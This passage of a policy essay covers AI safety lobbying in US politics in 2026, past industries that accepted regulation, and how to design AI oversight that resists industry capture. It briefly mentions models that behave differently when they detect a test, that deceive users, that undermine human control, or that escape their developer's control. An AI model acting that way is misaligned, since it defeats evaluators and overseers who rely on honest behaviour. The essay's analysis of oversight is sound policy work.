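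Anthropic replied in the same announcement that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, but this is little evidence of whether the advocates are independent.

A better test of safety advocates' independence is whether they oppose Anthropic when its interests and theirs diverge. Hashim reports that they widely criticised Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, which ruled out the government-set standards and stricter state rules that ARI had requested from the Senate a month earlier. Anthropic's money has evidently not stopped the movement from criticising the company.

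Anthropic's funding may influence which parts of the movement grow, much as company funding can in academic research. Anthropic has reasons to fund campaigns for audits and transparency, but little reason to fund PauseAI's campaign to stop the company's work. Lawmakers will then hear more often from advocates of moderate rules, even if every group says what it believes.

### What changed in Congress

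The best-documented success came in the summer of 2026, when the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its override of state laws. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, they made the change after criticism from Public Knowledge, which had warned that the June draft would stop states from passing even light transparency rules.

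A sponsor rarely links a specific change to a specific group so clearly. Still, Lori Trahan had a reason to flatter a new supporter. House Democrats had also rejected the June draft within hours, so the sponsors would have had to change something anyway. Other groups also saw their advice in the new text. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Trahan's office, Calvin praises the sponsors for taking feedback seriously, while an organisation that studies AI auditing asks them to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

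On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders the letter in which ARI (2026) made its demands. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, as well as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. No labour union signed, although unions had opposed the June draft. The letter set out three minimum demands for any federal law:

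1. The government, and not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, including before a company uses them internally.
3. States keep the right to pass stricter rules.

The letter warned of "plausibly existential risks" but did not include a demand for a licence, cap or halt. Daniel Kokotajlo signed it even though his own plan goes much further.

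The July FRONTIER Act met only the second of the advocates' three demands. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised version of November also meets the third, and the SAFE AI Act of early December meets all three. In the text of the legislation, the advocates went from one demand met to all three in less than three months.

Safety advocates can claim only part of the credit. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported six days before the letter that senators from both parties were already preparing a bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, though senators expected none of them to advance. The summer's incidents had alarmed lawmakers without any lobbying. Democrats then won Congress. In *What the blue tsunami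 means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks their victory made strong AI laws much more likely, even though AI decided few votes.

The advocates got the clause they wanted on state laws, but the change also lost the bill its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. His office had promoted the July bill as a uniform national standard, and he has not formally joined the revised bill, which drops that standard.

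### Ballots, courts and employees

A California ballot initiative bypasses both the legislature and the governor's veto, which ended SB 1047. Its backers need roughly 550,000 valid signatures to put a new statute before voters. After Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots in October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed an initiative on the subject. OpenAI filed a competing one, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version. The prospect of a popular vote can therefore lead a company to negotiate. But this initiative was about protecting children, and a company would have much more reason to fight a measure that limited what it could train.

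On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The order they seek would restrain AI more than anything Congress has seriously considered. They are unlikely to get it, because a judge would have to stop much of an industry under a general business law, before the feared disaster had happened. If the case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the companies may have to hand over internal documents, which could help legislators even if the plaintiffs lose.

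Employees have had a faster effect. According to Curi, Greg Brockman cancelled his second donation to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. He withheld $25 million, more than twice the $11.7 million raised by the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers back. Companies compete fiercely for researchers, so a threat to resign puts more pressure on an employer than a protest outside its office. This influence depends on researchers being scarce, though, and may shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

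### Pressure on the advocates

Some companies have used the courts against advocates. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI was then defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its conversion into a more conventional company. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode was supporting at the time.

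Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed. But Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and messages about a state safety bill have little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes a far larger share of a small nonprofit's budget than sending one takes of OpenAI's.

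The subpoenas did not stop Encode, which supported SB 53 until it became law and then negotiated over the FRONTIER Act. Groups with less money or no lawyers may have decided to keep quiet, and they would be unlikely to say so publicly.

### Broad coalition or narrow focus?

Advocates disagree about whether to build a broad coalition around present harms, such as damage to children and higher electricity bills, or to talk mainly about catastrophe. The broad approach has the better record so far. Child safety groups helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a consumer group got the sponsors of the June draft to narrow it.

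The July FRONTIER Act also shows the danger of relying on such allies. Public Knowledge supported the act even though it still overrode state rules on catastrophic risk. Legislators can divide a coalition by protecting the laws that most of its members care about and trading away the rest. Public Knowledge signed the September letter, so the split was not permanent.

Groups that focus on catastrophe have achieved less in enacted law, but they raise issues that the others would probably leave out. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which a children's charity has no particular reason to ask for. Consumer and family groups also signed the September letter warning of existential risk, which suggests that advocates can state the danger plainly, as ControlAI argues they should, and still have allies who joined for other reasons.

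The advocates also disagree about how to deal with political parties and AI companies. Public First supports candidates from both parties, while the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic strategists, want to make AI money "politically toxic". Gage credits those two groups with defeating all 11 of their general-election targets, but this counts one senator twice, and nine of the ten politicians were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The national swing cannot explain the loss of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a further dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible one stay ahead. Anthropic's donations give the second camp an obvious advantage.

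After the election, *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026) claimed success for the Future of Life Institute's side. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if Democrats end up with 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they will need four Republicans to pass an AI law. Those four will be harder to find if voters come to see AI restraint as a Democratic cause.

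## When did other regulated industries stop opposing restraint?

Governments could restrain AI much more easily if AI companies stopped fighting it, as companies in some other industries have done. American chemical makers accepted both a phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals and international inspections of their plants. The largest American cigarette company lobbied for federal regulation of cigarettes, and several big polluters backed a cap on carbon emissions. But only the two chemical cases ended in strong limits.

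### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that the businesses involved employed more than 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

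The United States phased out most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, while European governments let their producers keep supplying them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont still opposed further rules, and it stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new studies made the danger look smaller and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulating.

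British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. The protocol has since ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

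Why DuPont changed its position is disputed. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC business, credited science, writing in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's view evolved with the best available evidence. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, also emphasises scientists, but as organisers as well as researchers. Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers persuaded the American government and DuPont, whose decisions changed what other governments and companies could do.

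The timing of the 1988 announcement supports the scientific explanation. In early March, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. An expert panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont reversed its decision three weeks after the refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

Science explains the 1986 change less well. In its statement that September, DuPont still said that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. The company had previously cited such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

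Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and to face less competition because they were harder to make. Refrigerator makers could bear the higher price because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But no customer would pay it while cheap CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. DuPont came close to admitting this in its 1986 statement, where it complained that neither the market nor regulation had rewarded substitutes and estimated that companies could introduce them in about five years with the right incentives.

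Profit doesn't explain the timing either, because DuPont had known about promising substitutes for years. According to Dialogue Earth, it patented a way to make the leading one in 1980 and then stopped funding the research. By 1986, however, American regulation had become a threat. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were arguing that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the industry's lobby group both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

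American rules alone would have let European producers gain at DuPont's expense again. A treaty would bind those producers too, and probably allow more time for the transition. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The threat of domestic rules therefore best explains when DuPont changed its position, and the substitutes explain why it backed a treaty instead of continuing to oppose restrictions.

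DuPont announced its CFC phase-out before substitutes were ready; alternatives for refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Once the treaty had made a market for substitutes likely, DuPont and its competitors raced to supply it. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont committed over $30 million to the search in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Falkner argues that these investments made it practical for governments to tighten the treaty.

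DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for a new DuPont product. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit civilian factories to check that nobody is making them. Several AI transition plans would need similar visits to data centres. The treaty opened for signature in 1993, and the US Senate approved it in April 1997 with strong support from the American chemical industry.

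The chemical industry had successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 treaty banning the use of chemical weapons, but by 1978 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a full ban. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) gives three reasons: American chemical companies no longer made such weapons, they could influence the treaty by helping to negotiate it, and opposing it would have been terrible publicity after the outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam.

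The companies won rules they could accept by taking part. They could agree in advance on what inspectors would see, and cover sensitive equipment. Most civilian plants would face no more than two routine inspections a year, each lasting up to four days. In 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts even asked negotiators to add more kinds of plant to the inspection list. The plants already on it were mainly in Western countries, so a longer list would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. It would also make cheating harder.

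Fred Webber, the association's president, testified at a hearing in April 1997 that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept inspections (U.S. Senate, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* put the number of companies affected at all at about 2,000.

Staying out of the treaty would also have lost the industry some trade, because members must restrict sales of certain chemicals to non-members. Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in imports and exports was at risk. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, pointed out that Webber's figures kept changing. Even the highest was less than 0.2% of the industry's $365 billion in yearly sales, so trade was probably a minor reason for the industry's support for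 the treaty.

Smaller companies had more to fear. Dixie Chemical made specialised chemicals in small batches, using secret methods it had developed itself. Its witness worried that an inspector could learn a reaction's temperature, ingredients and catalyst by watching it. Makers of common chemicals had fewer secrets to protect, because anyone could buy a licence to use their methods.

Trade secrets were a bigger obstacle when governments tried to add inspections to the treaty against biological weapons. American drug companies accepted yearly declarations, and investigations after an accusation, but not routine visits. They also demanded control over what inspectors could see, which helped weaken the proposal. The United States rejected it in 2001. The US government deserves much of the blame, partly because it mishandled a visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994.

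Frontier AI developers are more like Dixie and the drug companies than makers of common chemicals, since much of their advantage lies in training methods that competitors could copy. They would therefore probably object less to inspectors who check only whether chips are running than to those who examine what the chips are doing. Checking whether chips are running is enough to verify a full halt, but a rule that permits some training would need closer inspection.

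### How Philip Morris came to want regulation

From the 1950s, American tobacco companies disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1994 the heads of seven of them told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. States soon began suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and the lawsuits uncovered internal documents that contradicted years of public denials.

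In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising, and the states dropped their claims. The companies could still sell cigarettes, and they recovered much of the cost by raising prices. States also passed laws requiring other manufacturers to set money aside, so they could not easily undercut the companies that had settled.

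The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, fought the claim to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, a month before the Court ruled for the industry, Philip Morris decided to seek FDA regulation. The change confused both supporters and opponents of regulation, according to *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before Congress gave the FDA that authority.

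Some public health advocates thought Philip Morris had sincerely changed its mind, while others saw only self-interest. Regulation could help repair the company's reputation. Philip Morris also sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win smokers away from Marlboro. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

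Congress passed the bill in June 2009, after years of negotiation in which lawmakers tried to satisfy both Philip Morris and public health groups. It let the FDA restrict marketing and set standards for tobacco products, but the agency could not ban all cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Companies could also bring new products to market more easily if they were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. Most of the large health organisations supported the law, but Philip Morris had helped to write rules that protected its main business from the strictest form of restraint.

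### A coalition that split but still got its way

Limits on carbon emissions threaten the main product of oil and coal companies and raise costs for almost everyone else. The Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group formed in 1989, therefore drew members from many industries. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) finds that the coalition contested climate science, commissioned economic studies, tried to change how the public understood the issue, and lobbied politicians. It did this on $500,000 to $2 million a year, according to Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*.

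BP, Shell, Ford and General Motors left the Global Climate Coalition between 1997 and 2000, as membership became embarrassing and some companies began preparing for limits on emissions. The coalition disbanded in 2002, but by then President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which the coalition had opposed. According to State Department documents, he did so partly on the coalition's advice. A split among companies can therefore come too late to help, or have too little effect on the officials who decide.

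Later, some large companies supported a limit on emissions. BP, Duke Energy, Caterpillar and the aluminium maker Alcoa joined the US Climate Action Partnership, which published a plan to cap national emissions and let companies trade permits. In June 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill based on the plan.

Raising rivals' costs is part of the explanation, but a company profits from a rule this way only if the rule raises its rivals' costs much more than its own. Suppose two companies sell the same product, have equal costs, and each decide how much to produce. If a rule adds $3 to one company's cost per unit, its profit will rise only if the rule adds more than $6 to the other's. Otherwise, any sales it takes from its competitor won't make up for its own higher costs.

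Companies' behaviour fits this reasoning. Among more than 8,000 publicly traded American companies, those whose competitors were in areas that relied heavily on coal power were more likely to lobby for the bill. This is only a correlation, but the history of the utility Xcel Energy also supports the reasoning. Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was harder on competitors with older gas plants, and it backed a stricter one in 2007. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, offer a general theory of how companies move from opposition to support over several rounds of policymaking.

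Industry allies were enough to get the 2009 climate bill written and through the House, but it failed because the Senate never voted on it. Companies such as Noranda Aluminum, a competitor of Alcoa, had lobbied against it, and BP and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. The bill would also have needed 60 Senate votes during a deep economic slump, and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were reluctant to support it.

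### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

*Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022) describes several ways to weaken industry resistance. One is to penalize inaction through lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation, as US states did with tobacco. Another is to make alternatives more competitive, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont's CFC substitutes. It concludes that the best choice depends on a country's institutions.

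The table applies six conditions from these cases to two kinds of AI restraint.

| Condition | Where it helped | Safety duties for frontier developers | A halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable substitute | CFCs | Hardly needed, because companies can keep selling their models | Mostly missing |
| A threat of liability | Tobacco | Growing, but courts have few precedents | Weak: companies could pay for past harm and keep training |
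| A patchwork of rules worse than one standard | CFCs, where American rules alone would have helped European producers | Present but mild, since the state laws on frontier safety are similar | Absent: companies would prefer almost any patchwork to a national halt |
| A split between companies | CFCs; climate, without lasting success | Present: OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, while TechNet objected | Small: no large developer has backed a halt |
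| Equal treatment of competitors | CFCs and chemical weapons | Possible within the United States | Needs China to join and accept checks |
| Limits that touch only a small part of the business | Chemical weapons; CFCs, for DuPont | True of testing and disclosure | False for OpenAI and Anthropic; partly true for Google and Microsoft |

Safety duties meet most of the conditions at least partly, which helps explain why some developers have accepted them, but a halt meets almost none. The lack of a substitute product matters most, because several of the other conditions depend on having one. DuPont could support rules that bound all its competitors equally because it expected to do well under them. AI developers who all faced the same halt and had nothing else to sell would have reason to oppose it together.

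During a halt, AI developers could still charge for existing models and would save the cost of training new ones, so their profits might even rise for a while. But DuPont could expect higher prices and fewer competitors from its substitutes, whereas a halt would probably lead to lower prices and more competitors as other developers caught up. AI developers would also be giving up the models that their investors expect to bring in most of the future growth, while DuPont was giving up a mature product with poor profits.

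Some companies would lose more than others. Google would still have search and advertising, and Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. Aguirre's plan would allow specialised AI, such as systems that design drugs, which might one day serve as a substitute. But it would have to replace a general-purpose product that developers now sell to customers in almost every industry.

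AI restraint also lacks an obvious group of property owners to fight for it. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that worsen climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets it threatens, such as coastal property. An AI catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone's property, but few owners can identify a particular loss in advance. Banks and hospitals that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks are the closest to such a group, but better security might satisfy them without a halt.

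### Accepting a limit or avoiding a stricter one

A company that drops its opposition may have accepted restraint, or it may want a mild rule in place before lawmakers pass a harsh one. Its motives are often mixed, so it is more useful to ask whether the rule reduces the dangerous activity and whether governments can tighten it later.

DuPont at first preferred a slow treaty to a fast American phase-out. But governments could strengthen the Montreal Protocol as the evidence improved, and they did. By 1991, with substitutes on the way, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the timetable. Philip Morris, in contrast, supported a law that kept the regulator from banning its main product, however strong the evidence became.

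The rules that AI developers have supported so far are closer to the tobacco law. The Illinois law and the White House accord don't require any company to cancel a model, and Anthropic's draft bill would have kept the Commerce Department from setting standards for safe models. Amodei's November proposal to limit the speed of AI development would go further if Anthropic backed a bill that contained it. DuPont's history suggests that developers would be more likely to support such a bill, and later a stricter one, after they had invested heavily in products they could still sell under the limit.

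## How can restraint be designed to resist industry influence?

Few industries stop opposing limits on their main product, so a law on AI restraint has to work while companies are still trying to weaken it. Lawmakers can protect such a law in many ways, but most have little evidence behind them. The best evidence is about who chooses and pays auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will under the Illinois law. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, so many auditors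 were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions to the new system, which ran for two years and made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
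2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

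The factories also polluted less under the new system than under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected serious punishment.

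Because the researchers tested the four changes as a package, they could not tell which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them. The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

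An AI law could copy most of this design. An agency could assign evaluators to developers at random, pay the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But random assignment protects less when there are only a few large developers and evaluators hope to work with all of them again. Repeating a test is also less informative for AI than for waste water. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so both teams could get the same wrong answer.

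### Assessors inside AI companies

AI companies that admit outside assessors currently choose them and negotiate the terms themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

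Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, which helps readers judge how much the missing information matters. For an earlier exercise with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

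Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, but it could do less about social ties in a small field.

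OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

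Some delay in publishing flaws in AI models is reasonable. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says developers should hear first about security holes that attackers could exploit, but it puts most flaws in a model's behaviour in a separate category. If a model deceives its users, a long delay may protect the company more than the public.

OpenAI's limits on assessors' access may matter more than its power over publication. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

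Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six who would spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

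Apollo could complain openly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. That right is worth writing into law, but it did not get Apollo more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. OpenAI therefore remains free to end the arrangement.

### A formal place for public interest groups

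Honest audits achieve little if the agency that receives them won't act. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a dilemma in designing such an agency. Inspectors who deal with the same company for years can learn to solve problems with it instead of going to court, but the company also gets more chances to befriend or bribe them. Agencies usually respond by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, which also makes cooperation harder.

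Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group to the relationship, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would have three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part when the regulator and the company negotiate
- to sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator

If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could expose the failure or bring the case itself. Businesses could also fill this role. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the public's interest in well-made cars, because they buy so many. For AI, hospitals and banks could help enforce rules against cyberattacks. Insurers are another possibility. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article by Ayres and Braithwaite, cites cases in which insurers pushed for tough safety standards to reduce their losses.

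A company could also try to capture the public interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that a group could lose its place if it went easy on the industry. Their article discusses choosing the group by having political parties name their preferred groups before an election, or by giving each citizen a voucher to fund one. Any version for AI should also make the groups disclose their donors, since some, like Public First Action, take money from developers.

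The 1991 article calls the case for tripartism "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, doubts that tripartism would make regulation serve the public better, because interest groups exert influence in many subtle ways. For AI, full access to a regulator's files would also create a security risk, because more people would have secrets that a hostile government or a competitor would want. A group might therefore have to send a few staff with security clearance.

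### Officials, employees and meetings

An agency with its own technical staff and enough computing power to run tests would depend less on companies for data and cooperation. The Roosevelt Institute (2016) identifies that dependence as a way for industry to gain influence. The agency would have to pay well, because its recruits could earn far more at an AI developer.

Higher pay alone may not protect officials from influence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. Most lobbying isn't corruption, but the result is a reason to combine better pay with outside checks.

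A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated would weaken their incentive to favor the company in the hope of a job there. It would also deter experts from government jobs if their other options are mostly at AI companies. A narrower rule could let former officials do technical work at a developer but stop them from lobbying their old agency or handling matters they worked on there. People who moved from a developer to the agency could similarly stay out of decisions about their former employer.

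Whistleblower protection can help expose information that companies withhold. California and Illinois protect only employees who work on safety risks, so a contractor who discovers a false safety claim may have little protection. The US False Claims Act goes further by letting private citizens sue companies that defraud the government. After Congress strengthened the act in the 1980s, citizens brought many cases, mostly against defence contractors. A similar law for AI could let an employee sue a developer that lied to a regulator, though it would also encourage some baseless suits.

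Agencies could also publish a log of their contacts with companies, including meetings with executives who don't have to register as lobbyists and any draft rules the agencies share. The public learned that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its draft export conditions only because the company's lawyer testified under oath. But disclosure doesn't stop influence. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI even though campaigners could count technology companies' meetings with the European Commission.

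### Rules that are hard to erode

After a law passes, companies can still gain by persuading officials to postpone it, grant an exemption or leave it unenforced. An automatic trigger removes some of these opportunities. If an event named in the law occurs, such as a model escaping its developer's control, a consequence such as a pause in releases would follow without any official having to decide. Ayres and Braithwaite compare punishments that officials cannot waive to an army burning the bridges behind it, because both show an opponent that retreat is impossible. However, a false alarm could stop a harmless model.

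Deadlines for officials work best when missing them means the strict rule applies. If a law barred the release of models above a certain size until an agency had issued safety standards, companies would want the agency to finish quickly. In the EU, by contrast, late standards became a reason to postpone the rules. Lawmakers can still change a deadline, but they have to do so openly.

If a federal law sets only minimum requirements and lets states go further, a company that gets it weakened still faces the stricter states. The three federal proposals of December 2026 all take this approach. Advocates gain similar protection by working in several venues, including state legislatures, Congress, the courts and the EU. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California, for example, they could still win audit requirements in Illinois. But developers must then follow several sets of rules, and poorly funded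 advocates must fight in every venue while companies look for the friendliest one.

Courts are harder to lobby than legislatures. Federal judges serve for life, so a super PAC cannot threaten to finance their opponents. Liability also gives a company a reason to be careful even when its regulator is weak. But a developer worth $1 trillion that caused $3 trillion of damage could pay at most a third of it. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters by giving insurers a reason to inspect developers beforehand.

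Officials must also be willing to use the penalties they have. If the only penalty is to switch off a model that millions of businesses rely on, the industry's structural power will protect it from punishment for ordinary violations. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a ladder of penalties, which for AI could run from warnings through daily fines and a ban on new training runs to the loss of a licence. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some, including the central bank and agencies that could refuse to allow a new drug, had enormous powers they hardly ever used. This fits the idea that a severe final penalty makes companies cooperate earlier, but the study could not measure how effective the agencies were.

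### Fixed rules or discretion?

Fixed rules leave officials fewer decisions for companies to influence, but they become outdated quickly because AI changes fast. Ball points out that several thresholds based on training missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. Efficiency gains cause a similar problem. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a developer could match a model at the legal threshold with an eighth as much. A rule based only on that threshold would not cover the new model.

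Giving an agency discretion to update the rules solves this problem, but gives companies a reason to lobby the agency. Anthropic's draft federal bill avoided discretion by giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards. According to Hashim, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change.

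One compromise is for Congress to set minimum restrictions, which the agency could tighten on its own but loosen only with a vote in Congress. Companies might still persuade the agency never to tighten anything, so the law could also lower the threshold at which the restrictions apply every year unless the agency published its reasons for keeping it unchanged. A rule like this would sometimes be stricter than the danger justified. Courts could guard against abuse by reviewing each order soon after it takes effect.

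### Giving companies less reason to fight

Lawmakers can also reduce opposition by changing what companies would lose under restraint. Cases in which industries came to accept limits suggest several ways to do this.

If restraint exempts small developers and specialised AI, fewer companies have a reason to oppose it. But developers can exploit each exemption, for example by splitting a project between two companies.

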